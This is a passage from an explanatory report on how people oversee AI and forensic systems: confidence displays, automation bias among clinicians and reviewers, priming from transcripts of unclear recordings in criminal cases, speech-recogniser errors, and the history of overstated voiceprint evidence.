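The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it didn't reflect how hard it was to tell similar pieces apart. It rose when the instructions were vague but hardly changed when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that looked like the right one, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. When the added pieces changed the model's choice, it usually switched to one of the lookalikes and was almost as confident as before. A voice system with the same weakness could be confidently wrong about a suspect whose brother sounds like him.

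The wording of a hedge may matter as well as its placement. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) cite an experiment by Kim and others (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version did. Poelitz and colleagues, however, say the same experiment showed no improvement in accuracy.

### Marked words, percentages and labels

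More detailed information about uncertainty is not necessarily more useful. Villavicencio and colleagues asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and gave them an AI answer to each. Half of the AI answers were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty was higher.

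Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4%, in the group that saw no uncertainty, to 73.0%. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong answers rose from 51.7% to 57.3%. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, these increases cancelled out, and accuracy stayed at about 65%. People may have agreed more often because the shading made the unshaded words look verified.

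Scores for each reasoning step did not raise agreement, but they reduced checking. With these scores, people clicked a source link in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The displays also differed in design and in how the model's uncertainty was calculated, so the effects can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

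*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared formats in a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons with or without a sentence expressing confidence, or no indicator.

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones, at 3.77 compared with 3.62 out of 5. They initially trusted percentages slightly less than labels or source icons, but the format made no difference once they learned whether the answer was right. The researchers assigned high and low confidence equally often to right and wrong answers, so the display could not have helped anyone find an error. The experiment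 shows that people respond weakly to a single confidence display, but it doesn't test whether they could learn to use an accurate one.

Interviews with eight chatbot users suggest one reason for the weak response. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, some read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. A report can avoid this confusion by explaining the figure, for example: "In tests on recordings like this one, 85 of every 100 answers with this score were right."

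### Confident wording in different languages

People also rely on confident wording when no number is present, and how much they do so depends on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 French-English, 45 German-English and 45 Japanese-English bilinguals. The participants read difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

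When the opening was emphatic, people relied on it 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test on exam questions, GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer when the model sounds certain:

risk = share of emphatic answers people rely on × share of emphatic answers that are wrong

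The result is 7.5% for English, 8.7% for French, 9.6% for German and 11.7% for Japanese. These figures are useful mainly for comparing languages, because the two rates come from different questions and the models date from 2024. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese, but Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer. A developer who translates a report therefore can't assume that "probably" will have the same effect in the new language, and should test the word with its speakers.

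Leaving out a statement of confidence affects how much people rely on what a system tells them. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

### Explanations that persuade

An explanation gives the reader something to evaluate, but it can create unjustified confidence if it seems sensible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it seems sensible to a reader, whether it helps the reader do a task, and whether it reflects the model's reasoning.

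Experiments reviewed by Poelitz and colleagues give some support to this concern. Bansal and others (2021) found that explanations could make people accept more AI recommendations without performing better than they did with confidence scores alone. Schemmer and others (2023) found that explanations helped people accept right recommendations but not reject wrong ones. Steyvers and others (2025) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. The effect of fluency is less well studied. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors defer more to a system, but reports no direct test among the studies it covers.

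In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, about five extra words describing the piece the AI had chosen helped considerably. Participants could compare that piece with the one they wanted. An explanation of a voice comparison needs something equally checkable. For example, anyone can verify a reason for doubt such as "The clip contains four seconds of speech, and the system has been tested only on clips of 15 seconds or more," whereas most investigators have no way to evaluate "The voices share a distinctive rhythm," even though it sounds expert.

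### Professionals who review images

Training lets professionals check an AI's answer against their own reading, but how well this protects against the AI's errors varies greatly. The table compares three studies of what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Study | Measure | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and others, 27 radiologists reading mammograms | Correct ratings, with right and then wrong AI suggestions | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
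| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, 20 radiology residents | Correct decisions on what to do next, with right and then wrong AI risk figures | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers of brain scans | Scans rated unremarkable, without AI and then with a false AI alarm | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |

The mammogram study, *Augmentation or erosion?*, used a simulated "AI". Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. That error rate is high, but the result shows that even very experienced readers can follow wrong suggestions from a system they have learned to trust. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms did not sway the most experienced readers, although each group had very few readers.

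*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stated probability. Residents read written descriptions of breast scans with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%". When the figure was wrong, advanced residents' median confidence in it fell from 5 to 1 out of 5, while early-stage residents' fell only from 4 to 3. For malignant cases, a wrong figure reduced early-stage residents' correct decisions from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents could recognise a bad figure because they could estimate the risk themselves. Because the cases were written descriptions, the study tested clinical judgement but not the ability to see a tumour.

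AI advice can also change how sure professionals are of their own answers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists became more confident with AI support, whether they were right or wrong. Among students and general dentists, this made confidence a poorer sign of accuracy. But two readers in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* showed no significant change in confidence, so the effect is not universal. If an investigator became more certain only because the software agreed, a supervisor who treats that certainty as a second opinion is partly counting the software's answer twice.

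In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students a real AI system's diagnoses of X-rays, along with its confidence as a percentage. The system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its advice generally improved accuracy, except when the advice was wrong or when students examined X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Nobody received the diagnosis without the percentage, so the study can't show whether the percentage helped.

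The clearest evidence that AI can improve final decisions comes from real use. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports that AI corrected 4.1% of inexperienced doctors' diagnoses and wrongly overturned 1.5%, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. This gain requires the doctors and the system to make different mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and others (2020) in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so when its confidence was low they had no better judgment of their own to rely on.

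Voice comparison may resemble that experiment more than the fracture clinic. Of the ten experienced listeners described earlier who received a speaker-recognition system's score, only one made fewer errors than the system alone. An investigator therefore adds little by listening to the doorbell clip again, but can check the suspect's alibi or phone records, which don't depend on the sound. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends adding confidence measurements to reduce over-reliance. The evidence suggests that this will help only if confidence is lower when the AI is wrong and low confidence leads to a better check than looking at the same image again.

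### How a threshold changes the overseer's job

An overseer usually sees only the cases that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the remaining ones are harder to recognise.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people catch face recognition errors. They asked 801 untrained reviewers to judge 12 pairs of faces each without seeing the algorithm's decision. Some pairs showed the same person, and the rest showed different people whom four commercial algorithms had scored as very similar. Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the different-person pairs that would pass only a loose similarity threshold and 21% of those that would pass a much stricter one.

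The next table applies these rates to a million comparisons between different people. It assumes that reviewers miss 21% of the few pairs that score higher than any in the experiment, which is probably optimistic.

| False-match rate at the threshold | False matches sent for review | Missed by reviewers | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 11 | 11% |
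| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings increase the risk in uses such as law enforcement because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. The table shows that the number of missed errors still falls sharply, from 88 to 2, but a reviewer's approval becomes weaker evidence of a match. At the strictest setting tested, reviewers accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones, so their "same person" had a likelihood ratio of only about 3, which is too low for a police force to treat it as confirmation.

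Those true matches were deliberately difficult, so reviewers would normally reject fewer of them. However, the photographs were better than most real ones. Reviewers also wrongly accepted nearly twice as many of the hardest false matches from some algorithms as from others, even though the algorithms were about equally accurate. Anyone buying a system for human review should therefore test the reviewers on the errors that system actually makes. It also makes sense for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's, since Edakoth and colleagues note that seeing it can make them less likely to catch a mistake.

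The closest evidence for sound comes from speech transcripts with doubtful words underlined. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested nine speech recognisers on 90 English recordings. Even with the best confidence threshold for each transcript, which nobody would know in advance, about half of the flagged words were correct and about half of the errors were not flagged.

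Thirty-six German speakers then corrected transcripts while listening to the recordings once. They removed 47% of the errors without any flags, 48% with a moderate number of flags, and 45% when the system flagged 13% to 21% of all words. Only about 6% of the words were wrong, so most of the flags in the last version must have marked correct words. With a moderate number of flags, people were more likely to correct flagged errors than unflagged ones, but they did not correct more errors in total, so the flags appear only to have redirected their attention. The flags might have helped more if people had had time to replay the audio.

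### A calibrated alert for a rare event

A limited search found no published false-alarm rates for deployed alert systems that report their confidence to operators, so this example of the effect of a low base rate uses invented numbers. Suppose microphones across a city pick up 10,000 loud bangs a month, ten of which are gunshots, and an operator takes five minutes to check each alert.

| Threshold | Gunshots that trigger an alert | Other bangs that trigger an alert | Chance that an alert is a gunshot | Checking time per month |
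|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% (about 10) | 10% (999) | 1% | 84 hours |
| Medium | 90% (9) | 1% (100) | 8% | 9 hours |
| High | 70% (7) | 0.1% (10) | 41% | 1.4 hours |

At the medium threshold, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 90. If the developer calibrated the system on equal numbers of gunshots and other bangs, the system would report "99% gunshot", yet 11 out of 12 alerts would be false. Operators would soon learn to ignore the figure. Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which people's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the stated confidence.

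A system calibrated for this city would report 8%. Though low, that is about 80 times the probability for an average bang, and the alert is worth checking if missing a gunshot is at least 12 times as bad as having to check an alert. The message could read, "About 1 in 12 alerts like this is a gunshot." An operator who dismissed every alert would be right 92% of the time and miss all nine gunshots, so a manager should measure how many real events operators catch, not how often they are right.

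If operators reviewed the alerts and judged bangs as well as the untrained reviewers judged the hardest faces, they would confirm six of the nine gunshots and 21 of the 100 false alarms. A confirmed alert would then be real 22% of the time, but the operators would have discarded three gunshots.

The operator can do better if the system shows how strong each alert is. Of the 109 alerts above the medium threshold, 17 are also above the high one. An operator who checked those 17 first would review seven of the nine gunshots in under an hour and a half.

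## Reporting the words in an unclear recording

An overseer can only check a system's answer properly if their own judgement is independent of it. This is difficult with a transcript of an unclear recording, because reading the transcript changes what a person then hears. Most transcripts also don't show how strongly the recording supports their wording. The line "I'll get him" looks the same whether the speaker said it clearly or the transcriber guessed it from a murmur.

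A few wrong words in a transcript can change a case. *Why "Ad Hoc Experts" Should Not Provide Transcripts of Indistinct Forensic Audio* (French and Fraser, 2018) mentions a police transcript that read "shot a man to kill". Expert analysis showed that the words were "showed the man the ticket".

### How listeners fill the gaps

Speech is a continuous stream of sound, although it seems to consist of separate words, and it often contains too little information to identify them. Listeners supply the rest from what they know and expect, usually without noticing. In *Forensic Transcription*, Fraser, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, describes playing a conference audience three instances of the word "year" cut from a fairly clear recording. Nobody could identify the word, or even tell that it was the same word each time. In the full recording it came after "first", "second" and "third",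 and everyone recognised it at once.

Priming occurs when a suggestion changes what a person then hears. It is usually helpful, and it is why a good transcript can make a poor recording intelligible. But a wrong suggestion can leave a listener just as confident in what they hear. People who mishear a song lyric can often tell from the rest of the song that they have it wrong. With a covert recording, nobody in court knows the true words, so there may be nothing to correct the mistake. Priming also affects neutral listeners, who can't prevent it by trying harder.

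### The crisis call

In 1994, David Bain phoned New Zealand's emergency services to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered. A jury convicted him of the murders the following year. While digitising the call for a retrial in 2009, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides rejected this reading but disagreed about what, if anything, Bain had said. The jury heard the call without those four seconds and found him not guilty.

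Fraser and two colleagues then used the call to test what might have happened if the jury had received the officer's version. *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (Fraser, 2011) summarises the results from 190 listeners, who learned about the case in stages. Almost nobody heard the phrase before someone suggested it. In the group that received the suggestion early, about 30% then heard it, and about half of these (15% of the group) still heard it at the end, after learning that the experts had rejected it.

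The second group learned of the phrase only at the end, from an account that also said the experts had rejected it, yet 14% of them still heard it. A report that says "an earlier draft wrongly had him saying this" can therefore lead people to hear the wrong words in the recording.

Listeners were more likely to judge the caller guilty if they heard the phrase, but also if they had distrusted him before they knew about any murder. This makes it hard to say how much the phrase itself affected the verdicts.

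In *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, Fraser and Kinoshita (2021) tested whether a better interpretation of a recording protects people from a worse one. Fifty students played a 15-second extract as often as they liked, first with no suggestion about the words. They then received two suggestions, the officer's phrase and "I can't breathe", which some of the experts had tentatively proposed. Half of the students received the suggestions in the opposite order.

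None of the students heard the officer's phrase unprompted, but about half accepted it once it was suggested, whether it came first or second. In the group offered "I can't breathe" first, 84% had accepted that reading moments before the officer's phrase was suggested. The share of all students who heard no words fell from 38% to 14% after the first suggestion, although the four-second clip may contain no words.

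The students only had to say whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, and a cautious listener could agree to that without clearly hearing it. However, nearly all of those who heard the officer's phrase first and accepted it said they were confident. Fraser and Kinoshita also think the wrong phrase made people less receptive to the better one, because only 68% accepted "I can't breathe" when it came second. The difference from when it came first is four students, which could easily be due to chance.

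### The pact case

In a 2008 Australian murder trial, the defendant had made some kind of pact with a man already convicted of the killing. He was guilty of murder if they had agreed to commit it, but of a lesser crime if they had agreed only to conceal it. A detective transcribed a whisper on a covert recording as "at the start we made a pact". The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and he received a 30-year sentence.

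The defence consulted Fraser in 2011, after the appeals had run out. Fraser concluded that neither the individual sounds nor the rhythm of the whisper fitted the phrase. An application to review the conviction was rejected on the grounds that the trial had followed every legal procedure.

Fraser and Stevenson (2014), in *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, played 14 seconds of the recording to two sets of listeners. Those who knew nothing about the case never heard the phrase unprompted, and suggesting the phrase to them had only a weak effect. When listeners first read a story similar to the trial, a majority accepted the phrase, and many then relied on it in their verdicts. The phrase seemed to confirm the story that had made it sound right. This is the double counting of case information described earlier, but here it happens while the person is listening.

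According to The Conversation's *Covert recordings as evidence in court*, almost everyone who had accepted the phrase rejected it after being encouraged to listen critically, though people who knew the case were less likely to. But participants took at least ten minutes to assess those 14 seconds. At that rate, checking the whole half-hour recording would take about 20 hours, and few lawyers are likely to listen for that long.

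### An invented phrase

The next experiment, in Fraser's *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (2017), used one minute of the same covert recording and a made-up phrase, "Adelaide bank account", that vaguely resembled some of its syllables. First, 76 native English speakers with good hearing transcribed the minute without help. Their versions of one passage ranged from "money, market share" to "money barbeque garden shed".

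Fraser then asked 37 of them to find the invented phrase and the other 39 to find the detective's phrase. Afterwards, they could transcribe the recording again if they wished.

| | "Adelaide bank account" | "At the start we made a pact" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the phrase before any suggestion | 1 of 76 | 0 of 76 |
| Found it in the expected place when asked | 37 of 37 | 11 of 39 |
| Wrote it in their second transcript | 24 of 30 | 7 of 31 |

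Asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there, so the middle row probably overstates how many people heard it. The last row is better evidence, because those people could have written anything. The suggestion also affected other parts of the recording. In a different 15-second stretch, the share of people who wrote "bank" rose from 3% to 37%.

Nobody knows what the speaker said, so the experiment can't prove that the invented phrase is wrong. Fraser rejects the phrase because it ignores the syllables around it. Of the 24 people who wrote the phrase, 23 wrote no other words next to it.

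The invented phrase was more persuasive than the detective's because it roughly fitted the sound. Nineteen people had written "bank account" before any phrase was suggested to them. Automatic transcripts are likely to mislead listeners in the same way, because speech recognisers choose words that fit both the sound and ordinary usage. Their mistakes will tend to be plausible words that listeners can easily hear in the recording.

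Fraser ran or helped run all of these experiments, has worked for the defence in such cases and campaigns for reform. But other researchers have found similar effects. Lange, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence*, found that both a transcript and a legal setting could bias how people interpreted harmless, degraded recordings. Giroux (2022), in *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, found that information about a case could bias what people heard. The effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on the recording and the phrase, so none of these percentages applies directly to a new case.

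### Why courts trust listening and warnings

Courts treat understanding speech as common knowledge, so the jury decides what a recording contains. The recording is the evidence, and the transcript is only an aid. *Transcripts of indistinct audio recordings* (McMahon and Fraser, 2023) describes the usual safeguards in Australia. The defence checks the police transcript and tries to agree a version with the prosecution. If they can't agree, the judge listens to the recording. The judge then tells jurors to rely on what they hear wherever it differs from the transcript.

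*The development of legal procedures for using a transcript* (Fraser, 2021) traces much of this to *R v Menzies*, a New Zealand case from the early 1980s. The jury could not understand the recordings after hearing them twice. The judge at first refused to allow a police transcript, partly because jurors could listen repeatedly. He then tried listening with the transcript and found it so helpful that he let the jury use it. The Court of Appeal approved in 1982, reasoning that the officer had become a temporary expert by playing the tapes "over and over again".

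The judge's reasoning was sensible given what he knew, but a persuasive wrong transcript could have given him the same experience. The officer could probably hear more than others because he knew the case, but some of what he believed about it may have been false. In *Eastman*, a 1997 Australian appeal, the court added that a defendant should easily be able to supply the right words if the police version was wrong. A defendant can't do that if the recording contains no words, or if even the speaker can't make them out years later.

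All these safeguards depend on someone comparing the transcript with the recording and deciding whether the transcript is right. If the transcript has changed what that person hears, the comparison will tend to confirm the transcript. A warning doesn't solve this, because a juror can follow it conscientiously and still hear the wrong words. The students in Fraser and Kinoshita's experiment had several advantages over jurors. They knew the experiment was about perception, had no misleading information about the case, and had first heard the recording without a transcript.

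Withholding the transcript is not a good solution either. French and Fraser accept that, without one, jurors would make out little or nothing of a very poor recording, or might imagine too much.

The Eastman case also shows a weakness in having experts correct a draft. The recordings at David Eastman's 1995 murder trial were of him whispering to himself at home. According to *The Eastman transcripts* (2024), experts on both sides reported serious problems with the police transcripts, but the judge checked them against the audio and gave them to the jury. The experts had made their own versions by editing the police transcripts, and late in the trial one expert began to suspect that this had influenced what he heard. A court quashed the conviction in 2014, mainly because of flawed gunshot-residue evidence. A second jury, which did not receive the police transcripts, found Eastman not guilty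 in 2018.

A person who corrects a machine's draft is in the same position as those experts. Editing is faster than transcribing from scratch, and it is usually harmless when the speech is clear. When a passage is unclear, the editor may only confirm the machine's guess.

Some judges have become more cautious. In a 2021 ruling that McMahon and Fraser describe, an Australian judge placed "particularly limited weight" on transcripts that detectives had amended, though he still resolved the disputed passages by listening to them himself. In August 2023, a working group set up by the Supreme Court of Victoria was considering reform.

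### Why enhancement can make things worse

Audio engineers can often reduce the noise in a recording, and courts have readily accepted the results. In *R v Giovannone* (2002), an Australian court called this kind of enhancement "the aural equivalent of the use of a magnifying glass". The jury normally decides whether the enhanced version is clearer, but a recording can sound cleaner even when its words are no easier to identify.

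Fraser's *How 'Enhanced' Forensic Audio Is Evaluated in Criminal Trials* reports two experiments. In the first, 60 people heard a short recording whose true content was known to the researcher, and 62% thought the enhanced version was clearer. Half of them transcribed the original and half transcribed the enhanced version. Some interpretation was offered by 80% of those with the enhanced version, compared with 47% of those with the original. Apart from the word "fish", nobody's transcript resembled the true content.

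About 15 of the 30 people who heard the enhanced version got "fish" right, compared with seven of the 30 who heard the original, so Fraser's conclusion that enhancement did not make the recording more intelligible is slightly too strong. Most of this difference may come from more people being willing to guess. Among those who offered an interpretation, the success rates were about 63% with the enhanced version and 50% with the original. The enhanced version also led many more people to write down words that nobody had said.

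The second experiment used a murder-related recording that seems to contain typing and no speech. According to news coverage, enhancement had revealed four incriminating phrases. None of the 78 participants heard anything like them unprompted, but enhancement made the false transcript more convincing. After reading the phrases, 63% of those who heard the enhanced version accepted at least one, compared with 24% of those who heard the original.

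Fraser (2020), in *Enhancing Forensic Audio*, compares an unclear recording with a blurred photograph of a number plate, an example from the UK's Forensic Science Regulator. People read the blurred characters fairly confidently, but a sharp photograph of the same plate shows completely different ones. Sharpening the blurred photograph would only make people more confident in the wrong characters.

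Fraser also wrote that no general technique had been shown to make indistinct speech more intelligible, but that claim relied on research from 2007 and 2011. The Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence in Melbourne is now testing newer methods, with both reliable and unreliable transcripts. Machine-learning software may do better, but some of it generates clean speech instead of just filtering out noise, so it could add a crisp consonant that was never in the recording. A report should always make the original recording available and identify the software used to process it.

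### How a speech recogniser chooses words

Speech recognisers also fill gaps from expectation. Older ones did this in two separate parts, one that scored how well each candidate phrase fitted the sound and one that scored how common the wording was. For two candidate readings, A and B, the calculation is Bayes' rule again:

odds of A over B = how much better A fits the sound × how much more expected A is

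Suppose the man at the door said an unclear word between "I'll" and "him". The sound fits "pay" twice as well as "get", but "I'll get him" is five times as common as "I'll pay him". The odds are 5 to 2 in favour of "get", so the recogniser writes "I'll get him" with 71% confidence, even though the sound fits "pay" better.

If the investigator's prompt mentions a threat, the system might consider "get" 20 times as likely as "pay" before it takes the sound into account. The odds of "get" then rise to 10 to 1 and the confidence to 91%, even though the recording has not changed.

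Many newer recognisers combine the acoustic model and the language model in one neural network, which writes text piece by piece, as an audio-language model does. Developers often calculate a word's confidence from the probabilities of its pieces. The result is a posterior probability, so it does not show how strongly the sound supports the word.

A word's confidence score is also calculated as if the earlier words were right. Once a recogniser has written "shot a man to", the word "kill" becomes a likely continuation and may get a high score, even if "shot" was the original mistake. If each word in a six-word phrase has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole phrase has only a 53% chance of being right. Words that the recogniser missed have no score, because they don't appear in the transcript.

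The tests by Kuhn and colleagues and Javadi and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that word confidence is a weak guide to errors. Neither study used covert recordings, so they don't show how well a current recogniser's confidence predicts errors in audio from a hidden microphone or a distant doorbell.

### Text where nobody spoke

A network that generates text can also produce a fluent sentence from noise or silence. It keeps choosing likely pieces of text until the most likely next piece is a marker that ends the text. If its training data included captions that did not match the sound, such as a closing message over music, it may have learned to write similar sentences when nobody is speaking. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes did this during pauses. Its failures do not show how often current systems invent text, but any system that works this way needs testing for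 the same fault.

Invented text is especially dangerous when a reviewer reads it before listening to the recording. The typing experiment suggests that some reviewers could then hear the invented sentence in the noise and approve it.

An investigator can run two checks on the recording. The first is to give the recogniser a stretch that contains only background noise. Any words it outputs are invented. The second is to replace the disputed seconds with that noise, keep the speech on either side, and run the recogniser again. If it outputs the same phrase, the phrase came from the surrounding words or the prompt.

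When a system can score particular readings, its developer can also estimate how much the sound contributed:

support from the sound = odds of A over B with the sound ÷ odds of A over B without it

In the example, the odds in favour of "get" were 5 to 2 with the sound and 5 to 1 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5, so the sound supports "pay" by a factor of two. With a real recogniser, this ratio is only a rough score, because replacing speech with noise can affect the network in other ways. The developer would have to calibrate the score on similar recordings with known words before calling it a likelihood ratio.

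Fraser and Kinoshita cite a 2012 analysis by Morrison and Hoy that calculated likelihood ratios for the disputed words in the Bain call and tested their validity. The choice of readings matters as much as the calculation, because "I can't breathe" may fit those four seconds far better than the officer's phrase even if both are wrong. The comparison should therefore include "no words" whenever the recording might contain none.

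### A procedure for listening

The transcriber, whether a person or a program, should begin without information about the case. Some background helps people hear accurately, so French and Fraser recommend releasing reliable facts in stages after the first attempt and recording each revision. These facts might include the names of the people present and where the recording was made. The transcriber should not be told the investigator's theory of the crime. If the transcriber is a program, the user should start a fresh session, as for voice comparison, and save each version of the transcript so that a reader can see which words appeared only after new information. The pact experiments showed that a case story can mislead listeners, but they did not test whether releasing facts in stages makes transcripts more accurate.

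Reviewers should write down what they hear before they see any draft, so that there is a record the draft could not have influenced. The draft may still sway them afterwards. All of Fraser and Kinoshita's students first listened without a suggestion, and about half still accepted the officer's phrase. If several people listen separately and none of them writes the incriminating phrase, the report should say so. Agreement among listeners is weaker evidence than it seems, because about a third of the students heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, and that may also be wrong.

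The reviewer can then compare the draft with rival readings and check whether each one accounts for every syllable. This kind of critical listening worked well in the pact experiments, at least for people who did not know the case. In the crisis-call experiment, simply offering an alternative did not protect people. But that experiment presented the readings one after the other and gave no measure of their support, so it did not test whether a side-by-side comparison with likelihood ratios would work better.

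If the sound doesn't clearly favour one reading, the transcript should have a gap. A guess in brackets with a question mark is still a suggestion, and 14% of one group heard the officer's phrase even though they had only read that it was wrong. French and Fraser compare a very poor recording to a smudged fingerprint. When experts find a print inconclusive, courts don't ask a detective for a personal opinion on whose it is. The gap also has to be in place before a draft circulates, because telling people later that the passage is unintelligible can't make them forget the words they have read. None of these experiments tested how readers respond to a marked gap.

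An investigator may still want the guesses as leads. The system can keep them in a separate file, with the support for each one, and leave them out of the transcript that goes to court. For the doorbell recording, a factor of two in favour of "pay" is too weak to justify including either word in the transcript, which could read "I'll [one word, cannot be resolved] him."

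## Writing the report without overstating or understating

A report on a voice, like a transcript that leaves a gap for an unclear word, should claim only what the recording supports. It overstates the evidence if it claims more strength than testing of the method supports, and understates it if it claims less. If tests support a likelihood ratio of 60, reporting 1,000 overstates the evidence, and calling it "inconclusive" understates it.

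A forensic expert overstated the evidence in several ways at the trial of Ledura Watkins, whom a US jury convicted of murder in 1976. The expert testified with "reasonable scientific certainty" that one hair from the scene was similar to Watkins' hair, and added that he had done thousands of hair analyses and "had never been wrong". The hair was the only physical evidence. Watkins was innocent and lost more than 41 years to the conviction (LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues, 2023, *Juries that don't understand forensic science can send innocent people to prison*).

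"Reasonable scientific certainty" corresponds to no error rate or likelihood ratio, though it sounds like the result of a measurement. Experts who say they have never been wrong have no way to know that from ordinary casework, because nobody tells them which hairs really came from the defendant. Experts also overstate evidence when they identify someone outright, give a number that no test supports, or leave out the limits of the method. Missing limits are the hardest to notice because every sentence in the report may be true.

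Understating evidence can also harm an innocent person. If the voice evidence is 60 times more probable if someone else was speaking than if the suspect was, a system that reports the comparison as "inconclusive" withholds evidence that might clear him.

### The voiceprint claims

Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, began promoting voice identification from spectrograms in the early 1960s. In the study that made the method famous, high-school girls matched spectrograms of single words from 12 speakers, with error rates of 0% to 3%. Poza and Begault (2005), in *Voice Identification and Elimination Using Aural-Spectrographic Protocols*, explain why this was much easier than a criminal case. The words were spoken in isolation, every voice had a match in the set, and the girls could keep comparing the spectrograms until they found the best matches. In a real case, the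 true speaker may not be on any recording the examiner has, so the best match may be someone else who sounds similar.

Kersta nevertheless testified that the method was as reliable as fingerprints, which people then wrongly believed to be infallible. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. King* describes a trial that depended on this claim. After the 1965 Watts riots in Los Angeles, a young man whose face was hidden said in a CBS documentary that he had taken part in the burning. Police secretly recorded Edward Lee King in jail, and Kersta concluded that the two voices were the same. Seven defence experts disputed the method, including a colleague who had monitored Kersta's work at Bell. The jury convicted King of arson, although Kersta's opinion was the only evidence that the voice in the documentary was his. According to Criminal Legal News, speech scientists and engineers then spoke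 out against the method, and the conviction was overturned.

Kersta had a financial interest in the method, since he made and sold spectrographs and earned money from training examiners. But the overstatement continued even after better research. Oscar Tosi of Michigan State University used a government grant to run a much larger set of experiments, which found false identifications in 2% to 6% of cases and false eliminations in 5% to 12%. In the hardest conditions, the rates were 6.4% and 11.8%. If 6.4% is the error rate for different-speaker comparisons and 11.8% is the rate for same-speaker comparisons, an identification in those conditions had a likelihood ratio of about 14 (88.2% ÷ 6.4%), which makes it useful evidence but very far from infallible.

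Tosi argued that professionals would make fewer errors in real cases because they would decline to judge poor recordings. Poza and Begault reply that he gave no scientific justification for this. Examiners had no objective rule for deciding when a recording was too poor to judge, and real telephone lines and changeable voices would almost certainly raise the error rates.

In 1976, the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the method, and a committee of its National Research Council reported in 1979. Koenig, an FBI agent, summarised the findings in the bureau's *Law Enforcement Bulletin*. The committee rejected the comparison with fingerprints, because a finger's pattern stays the same but a person says a word at least slightly differently each time. It also found that error rates varied widely with the voices, the recordings, the equipment and the examiner, and that researchers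 had measured them for only a few of the combinations found in real cases.

The committee wanted anyone who presented such evidence to explain its limits clearly to the judge or jury, but admitted that a full explanation might be impossible or very expensive. It did not recommend a ban. This was reasonable for scientists asked about accuracy rather than admissibility, but it left courts to decide whether to hear evidence whose error rate nobody knew.

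US courts were slow to reject voice comparison by spectrogram. Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999, in which 22 admitted it and 15 excluded it. The FBI stopped using spectrograms in court after the 1979 report but kept them for investigations until 2011. A federal court excluded the method in *US v. Angleton* (2003), and Morrison and Thompson found no later case in which it had survived a challenge under the federal standard for scientific evidence. The method is still used outside the United States. Morrison and Enzinger report that in the 2016 INTERPOL survey, 21 of the 44 agencies that could do speaker recognition still used spectrograms.

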